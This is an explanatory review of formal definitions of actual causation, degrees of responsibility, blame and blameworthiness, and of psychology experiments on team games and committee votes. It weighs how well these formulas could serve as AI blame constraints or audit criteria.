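# Can Formal Models of Actual Causation Encode Human Blame Judgments for AI Constraints?

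## Formal definitions of cause, responsibility and blame

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused. For example, the claim that a driver's speeding caused a certain collision is about actual causation, whereas the claim that speeding causes collisions is about a general tendency. Courts and accident investigators look for actual causes, and philosophers since Hume have tried to define them. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in the form of equations. Halpern and several co-authors have since used it to define numerical measures of an agent's responsibility and blame for an outcome.

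A developer who wants an AI agent to obey the rule "do not be to blame for harm" needs a formal definition of "to blame" that a machine can compute. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) requires a definition of responsibility that people can apply to an AI system's decisions and that the system can use while deciding. Beckers suggests that a natural way to build in such a definition is to have the system try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

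An exact definition of blame can still be wrong, because the people who write an agent's rules, and the people it might hurt, already have their own ways of assigning blame. If the formula gives zero blame where they see an obvious culprit, the agent can follow the rule exactly and still do what the rule was meant to forbid. The formulas therefore have to be tested against evidence of how people judge blame, which requires stating them precisely first.

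### Causal models and the but-for test

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation sets the value of one variable from the values of others, and the remaining variables take their values from outside the model. A full setting of these outside variables is called a context. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a computer program, because the left side takes its value from the right side and never the reverse. For example, if a dropped match starts a forest fire, an equation sets the value for the fire from the value for the match, but starting the fire some other way would not make anyone drop a match.

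An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This lets us use the model to answer "what if" questions. For example, to find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed at home, we replace the equation for the match with "no match" and solve the remaining equations.

Under the oldest test of causation, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if an intervention that changed the event would have prevented the outcome. Courts use this test routinely, and it works in most cases.

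It fails when two events are each enough. Beckers uses two assassins, both in position as snipers, whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if the first and second assassin shoot and 0 if they do not, and let V be 1 if the victim dies. One equation covers the case:

V = A₁ ∨ A₂

The sign ∨ means "or", so the victim dies if at least one assassin shoots. Both do. If we intervene to set A₁ to 0, the second assassin still shoots and V is still 1, so the first shot is not a but-for cause of the death. The same reasoning rules out the second shot, so the test finds no cause. If the equation used "and" instead, as with two weak poisons that are harmless individually, changing either action would have saved the victim, and both would be but-for causes. The problem is specific to overdetermination, where several events occur and each is sufficient by itself.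 It is serious for a rule about blame because two agents could escape the rule by doing the same harm together.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to keep the but-for test but to widen what one may change and what one may hold still while applying it. The version used here is the "modified" one, which Halpern (2015) published in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Write M for the model, u for the context, φ for the outcome, and X = x for the candidate cause, which may be one event or several taken together. The sign ⊨ means "it is true in this model and context that", square brackets enclose an intervention, and ¬ means "not". Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

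- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal; no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome actually happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that one may hold any other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from the cause. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

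Freezing W matters in cases of pre-emption, where one event brings about the outcome before a backup can. The assassins example only requires testing several events together. The first shot alone fails AC2, because setting A₁ to 0 does not save the victim, even with A₂ frozen at its actual value of 1. The two shots together satisfy AC2, because setting both A₁ and A₂ to 0 saves the victim. They also satisfy AC3, because neither shot passes AC2 by itself. The cause of the death is therefore the pair of shots, and each shot is part of a cause.

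Halpern and Pearl's original version also let one set the variables in W to values they never had, subject to a further condition that prevents misuse. One could then test the first shot in an imagined case where the second assassin held fire, so each shot counts as a cause by itself. Halpern suggests that what ordinary speakers call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition. A "yes" from a human should therefore be compared with "part of a cause" in the definition, and the chapters of evidence that follow depend on this reading.

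Every causal verdict is relative to a model, and small changes to the model can reverse it. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match start a forest fire, and either would have burned the forest down alone. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. Suppose a modeller adds a variable that records whether the fire started from the match without any lightning. The equations still give a fire in exactly the same circumstances, but the lightning is now a cause on its own and the match is not part of any cause. This is because removing the lightning while holding the new variable at its actual value, "no", removes the fire. Halpern regards this sensitivity as a virtue because it shifts the debate from the meaning of "cause" to which model best describes the world, which is what lawyers already argue about.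 It is also a risk when holding an AI developer to account, because whoever chooses the variables has some influence over who is blamed.

Critics also offer counterexamples that do not depend on a suspicious choice of variables. In one old example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, C does, and the prisoner dies. Everyone agrees that A's loading was not a cause of this death, and the modified definition gives that answer. Beckers changes the example so that C shoots only because B does not. If A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have prevented the death, so the modified definition now counts A's loading as part of a cause, even though A acted the same way in both versions. Beckers considers this a mistake and prefers a rival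 definition, under which a cause is a necessary member of a set of events sufficient for the outcome.

Halpern concedes in the 2015 paper that there is no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. According to a BSPS review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, a definition that works well on mechanical examples can conflict with intuition in law and everyday life, where moral feeling influences the judgment. Blame judgments also involve moral feeling, so the same conflict can arise there.

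### How responsible: 1/(k + 1)

An event either is or is not a cause, and this distinction is too coarse for many purposes. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with two elections, one in which Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0 and one in which he wins by 6 votes to 5. Everyone who voted for Mr B helped cause his victory in both elections, but a single vote seems to matter more in the close one.

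Their degree of responsibility captures the difference by counting. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event in the plain but-for sense. The degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1)

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. In the 6–5 election any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. After a 1001–0 landslide the figure would be 1/501.

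Chockler and Halpern wrote their formula for the original definition of cause. Under the modified definition, a single vote in the 11–0 election is never a cause by itself, because at least six votes must change to reverse the result. Each of the eleven votes belongs to many such bundles of six and so is part of a cause. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, adapt the formula to the modified definition by dividing 1 by the smallest total of events in the bundle plus variables held fixed. Here the bundle has six votes and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each vote's responsibility is again 1/6. Both formulas give each of the two assassins a responsibility of 1/2.

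Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. Those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. Some writers on AI liability want shares that do add up to 1. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party in the deployment chain a number from 0 to 1 for each harm, with any remainder assigned to an institution to bring the total to 1. Degrees of responsibility cannot serve as these shares without adjustment, because a court that used them to divide damages could collect more than the full amount.

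In 2014 Halpern called this fraction "admittedly a naive definition" and listed alternatives. Responsibility might halve with each extra change needed, as 1/2ᵏ, which would reduce each voter's degree of responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Or the formula might count the ways a voter can become decisive. Halpern imagines one voter who controls 8 votes and may split them, and another who controls 3, with all 11 votes cast for Mr B. The small voter becomes decisive if the large one splits differently, so one change suffices and the small voter's degree is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the small voter had a single vote and the large one a thousand, which seems too high. In the original example, only three of the large voter's eight possible changes make the small voter's three votes decisive, so a formula that counts them gives 3/8.

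### How much to blame: adding beliefs

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if the facts were known. People usually act without knowing them, and what they knew bears on whether they are to blame. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the combination is fatal. The doctor may have degree of responsibility 1 for the death even with no knowledge of the danger.

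Chockler and Halpern handle this by averaging. List the situations the agent considers possible before acting, each a pair of a model and a context, and give each a probability. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over that list:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility of the action in M and u)

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have degree 0. But before shooting, each assigned a probability of 1/10 to having the live bullet, so each has degree of blame 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. Responsibility depends on what happened, while blame depends on what the marksman had reason to expect, so a marksman who had the live bullet but was certain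 it was a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0.

The formula works with any set of beliefs and does not determine which to use. Chockler and Halpern point out three candidates: the beliefs the agent had before acting, the beliefs the agent should have had before acting, and the beliefs the agent has afterwards. Legal theories have used all three. The doctor who had never heard of the side effect has degree of blame 0 under the beliefs the doctor actually held. If the literature documents the side effect well, a lawyer will argue for using the beliefs of a doctor who had read it and checked the patient's blood pressure, which give a high degree of blame.

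Chockler and Halpern use "blame" as a technical term. They acknowledge that they left the agent's intentions and the other actions open to the agent out of their measures, and they consider both necessary for a moral judgment.

### How blameworthy: adding alternatives and costs

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an agent's degree of blameworthiness by comparing what the agent did with what the agent could have done, using the agent's beliefs beforehand about the results of each. This measure does not use the definition of actual cause.

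Suppose the agent took action a and could have taken action a′. The first ingredient is how much likelier the bad outcome φ was under a:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

If a′ would have been no better, δ is 0. The other ingredient is cost. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, and did not. The difference Bob could have made is as large as possible, δ = 1, and yet few people would blame him. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discount δ by the extra cost of the better action. With c(a) for the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

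δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value this takes over all the alternatives. A large N makes costs almost irrelevant; an N barely above the cost of the dearest action lets that cost excuse nearly everything.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. For the five deaths, δ is 0, so an agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for them. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is also the degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever has no cost. The original example includes no cost, but suppose doing nothing costs 0 and pulling the lever costs 2, perhaps because it injures the agent's hand. With N = 10, the discount factor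 is (10 − 2)/10 and the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.64. With N = 4, it falls to 0.4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation but give no rule for setting it, so N is a free parameter that can halve the result.

In the overdetermination example with two assassins, suppose that both shoot, that each believed beforehand with probability p that the other would shoot, that no shot ever misses, and that an assassin loses nothing by holding fire. Shooting makes the death certain, while holding fire leaves its probability at p, so each assassin's degree of blameworthiness is 1 − p. Each assassin's degree of blame is the average of a responsibility of 1/2 if the other shoots and 1 if the other does not, weighted by the probability of each case, which comes to 1 − p/2.

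| Belief that the other will shoot (p) | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, each assassin is correctly certain that the other will act, and neither is blameworthy at all. Beckers calls it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for such a death. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, find the same problem in a larger group. A hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, though the group is clearly to blame. Their beliefs cannot be dismissed as unreasonable, since they turned out to be true.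 Friedenberg and Halpern propose computing blameworthiness for the group first, taking into account the cost of coordinating, and then dividing it among the members. They also caution that their notion matches at most one of the ways people use the word "blame", which is true of the whole family of formulas.

### Three questions and three grades of agreement

Psychologists who study these judgments ask people at least three questions: whether, or how much, someone caused an outcome; how responsible the person is for it; and how much blame the person deserves. The answers can differ within a single case. Most people would say the uninformed doctor caused the death, but many would hesitate to blame the doctor. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame or praise, and as a precondition for both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Fiery Cushman's 2008 finding that people's judgments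 of how wrong an act was depend largely on what the agent believed and intended, while their judgments of how much punishment it deserves also depend on what the act caused.

The formal definitions do not correspond one-to-one with cause, responsibility and blame. The Halpern–Pearl definition is a theory of cause, and the degree of responsibility is a natural candidate for responsibility. Blame has two candidates, the degree of blame and the degree of blameworthiness. Neither includes intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. An experiment in which people rate causes may support the Halpern–Pearl definition but still be weak evidence about blame.

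Formulas and people can also agree more or less closely, in verdict, ranking or size. They agree in verdict if people assign some blame where the formula gives a positive number and none where it gives 0. They agree in ranking if people blame one agent more than another whenever the formula gives that agent a higher number. They agree in size if an agent with twice the number gets about twice the blame. Agreement in ranking does not guarantee agreement in verdict. For example, people might blame the assassins less and less as p rises, just as the degree of blameworthiness falls, and still blame them a good deal in the last row of the table, where the formula gives 0.

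Published claims that formal definitions agree with human judgments are often about ranking. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility captures "at a qualitative level" how people allocate responsibility. Evidence about ranking cannot distinguish 1/(k + 1) from 1/2ᵏ, because both formulas put every case in the same order.

How closely a formal model must agree with human blame judgments depends on its use. An auditor deciding which of several agents to investigate first needs a ranking. Anyone who sets fines in proportion to blame, or subtracts a penalty for blame from an AI agent's reward in training, needs to know how much blame each agent bears, because the size of the penalty matters. A workable prohibition needs a threshold above 0, because nearly every useful action slightly raises the probability of some harm,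 and a rule against any blameworthiness at all would forbid driving to work. The degree of blame therefore matters for prohibitions too, at least near the threshold.

### Before the act and after it

These formulas can serve as constraints or as audit criteria, depending on when the calculation takes place. A constraint is a rule that shapes what an AI agent does, either during training or when it chooses an action. An audit criterion is a rule for deciding which agent or step is answerable after something has gone wrong.

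A constraint has to work with what the agent believes before acting. It needs a list of available actions, a probability for each situation the agent might be in, and the costs. It cannot use the definition of actual cause directly, since nothing has happened yet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly distinguish causality, which concerns what has already occurred, from blameworthiness, which they define in terms of the agent's beliefs before acting. They expect an autonomous agent to concentrate on blameworthiness.

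The calculation time grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions, but thirty independent yes-or-no uncertainties already produce more than a billion situations. A deeper difficulty is deciding whose beliefs to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver who sincerely thought the drive was safe by the beliefs a driver ought to have, and their formula can be applied to those beliefs just as easily. But an agent that is still choosing can use only its own beliefs. If its model of the world assigns the harm probability 1 whatever it does, the formula assigns no blame to any available action.

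In an audit, by contrast, the outcome is known, and the investigator must reconstruct a model of how it came about. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) does this for groups of AI agents and robots. It uses a variable to record whether each message between agents was present or absent, and adds variables for messages that someone had a duty to send but did not, such as a halt command. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and a degree of responsibility, which gives 1/2 each to two commands that were each sufficient on their own for the outcome. Finally, it reruns the recorded episode without the suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.

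Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs cannot support such a model when money or liability is at stake, because logs built for debugging do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of entries, or whether any are missing. Their system therefore has agents sign their messages. Even a perfect record does not settle blame, as Du and Chen show with an insider who issues a harmful command only if an innocent agent's message is present, and cites that message in the command. The innocent message is then a true but-for cause of the harm, with degree of responsibility 1. They therefore find an agent culpable only if its own conduct also breached a duty in force at the time.

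Audits are also harder to compute. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. But Alechina and colleagues show that causes and degrees of responsibility can be computed in polynomial time for team plans in which each step has exactly one set of earlier steps that makes it possible. For machines such as vehicles and industrial controllers, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) treats exact responsibility as impractical to compute and approximates it by random sampling.

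## Responsibility for team results and committee votes

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) uses a police shooting as a real case of overdetermination. On 6 May 2008, a drunk barrister fired a shotgun from a window of his house in London. After a five-hour siege, he aimed his gun at the officers outside, and police marksmen shot him dead. The post-mortem found three critical wounds, to the brain, heart and liver, and concluded that each alone could have killed him.

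In their causal model, each marksman shoots if the barrister aims and the police command has ordered the marksmen to be ready. With M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the three shots and D for the death, the last equation is

D = M₁ ∨ M₂ ∨ M₃

As with the two assassins, no single shot is a but-for cause. A shot becomes decisive only if the other two marksmen hold fire, so k = 2 and each shot has degree of responsibility 1/3. The modified definition also gives 1/3. The barrister's aiming has degree 1, because nobody in the model fires unless he aims.

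An inquest ruled that the marksmen had fired lawfully, in defence of themselves or others, so in law they were not to blame for the death they caused. Like Chockler and Halpern, Lagnado and colleagues do not treat the degree of responsibility as a complete measure of blame. They therefore test it on teams whose members share the same beliefs and aims, to remove differences in intention and foresight. The formula does best under these conditions, which favour it.

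### Team games

A shooting is a poor test of the formula because people may disagree about what would have happened otherwise, whereas the rules of a game determine the equations. Gerstenberg and Lagnado used a game in a 2010 experiment, which Lagnado and colleagues review. Each participant was on a team with three fictitious teammates. Every player had to estimate, under time pressure, how many triangles a complex figure contained. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

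For one group of participants, the team won if at least one player was exactly right, so two or three right answers overdetermined the win. For another, the team won only if every player came within two of the right answer, so two or three bad estimates overdetermined the loss. In both groups, a player's rating fell as more teammates' results would have had to change for that player's own result to be decisive. The degree of responsibility explained the ratings better than the plain but-for test, which assigns zero responsibility to every player when the result is overdetermined.

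A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that people may divide a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado designed a game in 2012 to distinguish the two accounts. Players had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times, and the team needed C and D to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Participants watched teams lose and directly rated how much individual players were to blame.

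If all four players fail, C and D would both have to succeed for A's failure to be decisive, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If only C succeeds, only D's result has to change, and A's responsibility rises to 1/2. If only B succeeds, three results have to change, because B would have to fail and C and D would have to succeed, so A's responsibility is 1/4. An account that divides a fixed amount of blame equally among the players who failed gives A the same blame in the last two cases, since three players failed in each. Participants, however, blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had. In another game with these relationships reversed, the pattern of blame also reversed.

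The figure of 1/4 depends on the original definition, which lets us suppose that B failed. The modified definition keeps B's success as it happened, so the team had all it needed from the pair A and B, A's failure is not part of any cause of the loss, and A's degree of responsibility is 0. Both definitions put the two cases in the same order, but they differ on whether A deserves any blame, which matters when the aim is to clear agents as well as rank the guilty.

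### How important a player seemed beforehand

The blame game also produced a result that neither version predicts. When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although two other changes would have made any of the four decisive. The difference is that the team needed both C and D to win, but only one of A and B.

The same trouble arises with bystanders to an attack. If any one of them could have stopped it and nobody did, each one's failure to act is a but-for cause, with degree 1, whether there were two bystanders or twenty. Yet people feel less responsible in a larger crowd. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that judges look back to see how close a person came to making the difference, which psychologists call pivotality, and also consider how much depended on that person before anyone acted. They call the latter criticality. One way to define it is

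criticality = 1 − Pr(team wins if the player fails) / Pr(team wins if the player succeeds)

If a team cannot win without a player, that player's criticality is 1, because the probability of winning when the player fails is 0. In a two-player team that needs only one success, where each player has an even chance of succeeding, the team is certain to win if the first player succeeds and wins half the time if the first player fails. The first player's criticality is therefore 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

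To test the idea, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online. Participants first rated how critical player A was in various team challenges. They then saw nine sets of four results and rated how responsible A was for the outcome on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". A simple rule assigned 1 to any player whose success the team needed and divided 1 equally among players who could stand in for each other. Its values correlated at 0.97 with the ratings of how critical A was, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A rule based on the chance that a player would turn out to be decisive correlated at only 0.62, because when each player is equally likely to succeed or fail, that chance is the same whether the team needs every player to succeed or just one.

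Criticality can lead people to rank responsibility in the opposite order from the pivotality formula. When all four players fail and the team needed only one success, A's success alone would have changed the result, so A has pivotality 1. When all four fail and the team needed every one of them to succeed, the other three would also have had to succeed for A to make a difference, so A has pivotality 1/4. Participants held A more responsible in the second case.

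Pivotality still matters when criticality is fixed. In one set of results, A was indispensable throughout. A's mean rating was 48 out of 100 when A was two changes from being decisive, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was decisive. In another set, the researchers kept pivotality at 1/2 and varied criticality. A's rating was 25 when two teammates could have replaced A and 66 when nobody could.

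Lagnado and colleagues combine the two measures in a weighted sum:

responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

Here a is a constant that adjusts for how people use the scale, and w is between 0 and 1. The correlation with responsibility ratings was 0.77 for pivotality alone, 0.67 for criticality alone, and 0.90 for the sum.

That last figure is weaker support for the fraction 1/(k + 1) than it looks. The sum still reaches 0.89 when the plain but-for test, which gives only 1 or 0, replaces the fraction, because the two measures of pivotality were almost interchangeable across the situations in the experiment. The individual result of 48 is better evidence, since the but-for test would clear that player completely. The sum also gives the human order for the two teams of four only if the weight w is above one half. Lagnado and colleagues let w vary from one set of situations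 to the next when they plotted the model against the ratings, so an auditor with a new case would not know which value to use.

### Committee votes

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum ran a larger test using votes in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015). They described committees of three or five politicians voting on a policy supported by one of the two main American parties. They varied the committee size, the number of votes needed, and each member's party and vote, which gave 5,312 combinations. They dropped combinations that differed only in the order of the members, leaving 340, and then those in which most members voted against their party's line, leaving 170. Each of 208 participants saw 17 of these and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a particular member was for the policy passing or failing. This produced 250 average ratings.

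The researchers fitted a weighted sum of five factors to the averages, and its predictions correlated with those averages at 0.79. The factors come in different units, so the table below also shows how much each one could change a rating in a committee of five.

| Factor | Weight | Largest effect on a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the committee that voted the same way (1/5 to 1) | −27.0 | 22 points |
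| Pivotality (1/5 to 1) | +15.1 | 12 points |
| Policy passed, rather than failed | +8.9 | 9 points |
| Criticality (0 to 1) | +6.7 | 7 points |
| Voted in line with own party | −3.7 | 4 points |

Pivotality had the expected effect at every threshold, but it was not the strongest factor. People held a member most responsible when nobody else had voted the same way. Pivotality and criticality together accounted for only a third of the variation in the averages, while all five factors accounted for 62 per cent.

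The effect of party shows why criticality and expectation need separate terms. Before the vote, a policy's success depends more on a committee member whose party supports it, and who is likely to vote for it, than on a member whose party opposes it. If the supporting party's member then votes against the policy, the vote is also unexpected, so criticality and expectation both raise that member's responsibility rating. When a policy passes, the two have opposite effects, because criticality is higher for the supporting party's member but a vote in favour is more unexpected from the opponent. Participants held members of the supporting party more responsible when policies failed, and made no reliable distinction between the parties when policies passed.

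Gerstenberg and colleagues asked only about members whose vote agreed with the outcome, so nobody rated a member who voted against a policy that passed, to whom the formula assigns exactly 0. The study is therefore good evidence about how people rank causes, but it doesn't show whether they agree with the formula about who bears no responsibility.

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports four voting experiments. One has the same number of participants (208), situations (170) and averages (250) as the 2015 study and appears to use the same data, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The later article also tests importance and surprise separately. In a new experiment, 40 people saw 27 of the scenarios and rated how important a member's vote was for the outcome and how surprising it was.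 Pivotality alone correlated at 0.88 with the importance ratings. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers also accounted for how many votes had contributed to the outcome.

They then used these people's ratings to predict how responsible the other 208 had held the same members in the 24 scenarios both groups saw. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual responsibility ratings. Responsibility was about 4.3 points higher for every ten-point increase in a vote's importance rating and about 1.4 points higher for every ten-point increase in its surprise rating.

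Over all 170 situations, a model that adds pivotality, the number of contributing votes and surprise reached 0.77. It reached 0.76 without surprise, and surprise alone reached only 0.29. Langenhoff and colleagues do find, using a statistical test on individual answers, that surprise improves predictions, but the causal factors account for nearly all of the model's predictive accuracy.

One of those causal factors, the number of votes that contributed to the outcome, may not be causal. The 2021 analysis treated it as causal because each cause seems less important when there are more of them. The 2015 analysis instead used the share of the committee that voted the same way as the member being rated, and interpreted it as a measure of how normal the vote was. But every member whom participants rated had voted with the outcome, so this share is the number of contributing votes divided by the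 size of the committee. Participants assigned more responsibility for a lone vote, but the data cannot show whether they did so because the vote was unusual or because no other vote contributed to the outcome.

### One committee worked by hand

In the last of the four experiments, 50 people judged five-member committees that needed two votes to pass a policy. One policy was to replace 33-gallon public rubbish bins with 60-gallon ones, and all five members voted for it. One member's vote would be decisive only if exactly one of the other four voted in favour, so three of them would have to switch. This makes k = 3 and the degree of responsibility 1/4, which is 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the mean rating was 40.

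The 24 policies differed in content and in how many members supported them. The comparison below averages the published means for each number of supporters.

| Votes in favour (two needed) | Other votes that must change (k) | Formula × 100 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 61 |
| 4 | 2 | 33 | 55 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 49 |

The formula gets the order right, and pivotality correlated at 0.96 with the mean rating across the 24 policies. But the formula overstates the differences. It assigns a member whose vote was decisive four times the responsibility of one who voted with the whole committee, while the difference in the ratings is less than twofold.

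However, the shape of the decline is close to the formula's. The line 36 + 52 × pivotality comes within about two points of all four averages. The rival formula 1/2ᵏ, with its own best line, misses by at most four, so the original fits these committees only slightly better. The constant of 36 is the main problem for anyone who wants to turn the formula into a penalty. Under the formula, a voter in a very large majority would have almost no responsibility, but the line stays above a third of the scale however large the majority is. No committee had more than five members, so it is unknown whether ratings level off there.

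Five voters' ratings for the policy on bins add up to about 200, so people evidently do not divide a fixed total among the participants. This matches the formula, which does not require shares to add up to 1.

### Unexpected votes and character

The content of the policy also affected the ratings. In another committee, all five members voted to make it illegal for people with disabilities to get a job. Each vote was as far from decisive as in the vote on bins, but the mean responsibility rating was 56 instead of 40. Participants also found the vote far more surprising (72 versus 18). When only two members voted in favour, the content made no such difference. Members who introduced corporal punishment in schools received a responsibility rating of 87, and those who changed the font of government documents received 88. Perhaps ratings that high had little room to rise.

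Langenhoff and colleagues explain the influence of surprise as an inference about character. An observer predicts someone's vote from the person's party and the other votes. If the vote matches the prediction, the party or the merits of the policy can explain it, and the observer learns little about the voter. If it does not match, the observer attributes it to something about the voter, such as a strong personal preference, rather than to the situation, and therefore holds the voter more responsible.

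To measure how surprising a vote is, their model starts with assumptions about how far each party supports the policy and how good the policy is, updates them by Bayes' rule on the other members' votes, and calculates the gap between the expected and actual vote. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with participants' ratings of surprise. But the experiments never asked participants what they thought of the voter's character, so the link from surprise to character to responsibility is a reasonable interpretation that the data do not test directly.

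The model also has an awkward consequence, which Langenhoff and colleagues credit to a reviewer. If a person known for behaving badly does so again, nobody is surprised, so the model predicts that people will hold them less responsible than a decent person who did the same thing. If observers instead compare the act with what a reasonable person would do, they should hold both equally responsible. An audit that measured surprise against an agent's own record would assign an AI system less responsibility the more often it had caused harm. The reasonable-person standard avoids this problem, but the experiments cannot show which comparison people make, because participants saw each voter act only once.

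### How easily someone else could have done it

Pivotality depends on how many changes separate an agent from making the difference, but not on how likely those changes were. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, study a case where the likelihood matters. A village needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor to build a ship. One of each agrees to help, and the ship gets built. If the carpenter had said no, the village would have asked the other carpenters one by one.

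Let pᵢ be the probability that replacement i would have agreed. The chance of finding a replacement is 1 minus the chance that all of them would have refused:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three other carpenters would each have agreed with probability 0.75, replaceability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. If they are busier and the probability is 0.25, replaceability falls to about 0.58. The model predicts that responsibility falls as replaceability rises.

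Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 people each. Half the participants judged craftspeople and half judged gears in a machine, where a spare gear could replace a broken one. In the first experiment, only the number of replacements varied. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears. The fitted model gives a score of 88 to a craftsperson nobody could have replaced and about 60 to one the village was certain to replace.

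That experiment does not separate replaceability from pivotality, since Chockler and Halpern's fraction also falls, by smaller and smaller steps, as replacements are added. The next experiment separates them by varying how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements scored 63 out of 100 when the replacements had time to spare and 70 when they were busy. Counting replacements cannot explain this difference. But the difference is small, and 17 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople were best described as holding everyone who helped equally responsible, whoever else might have stepped in.

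In the third experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg varied how available the actual contributor had been. An existing theory multiplies the chance that the contributor would have been missing by the chance that the project would then have failed, so it predicts more responsibility for a contributor who nearly did not take part. Contrary to this prediction, participants gave more responsibility to sturdy gears than to brittle ones. The effect for craftspeople was unclear. Some participants said they had inferred effort or quality from availability, which suggests that information meant to describe an alternative also changed their view of what the contributor had done.

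All the outcomes in these experiments were good. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harm, and cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people accepted money for the death of a mouse when they were trading in a market than when they decided alone. Traders could reason that someone else would make the deal if they did not. The experiment measured what people were willing to do themselves, so it does not show that observers blamed them less. This distinction matters for an AI developer because many copies of the same AI system can often do the same job, and a constraint that assigned less responsibility to replaceable agents would be weakest in those cases.

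### Causal role, wrongness and blame

Criticality and replaceability both extend the causal account, since they need only the equations and the probabilities of what others would do, without reference to anything in an agent's mind. The gear results support this reading because people assign less responsibility to a replaceable gear, much as they do to a replaceable carpenter, and a gear has no character to judge. The original degree of responsibility needs a model and the facts of one case, while these measures also need the probabilities of events that did not happen.

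If Langenhoff and colleagues are right about why surprise at an unexpected vote matters, a model of how votes produce an outcome cannot capture its effect, however detailed the model is. Two votes can have the same effect on the outcome, be joined by the same number of other votes and have the same chance of being replaced, and still reveal different things about the people who cast them. Responsibility in these studies is therefore mostly causal, but a small part of it depends on what a vote reveals about the voter.

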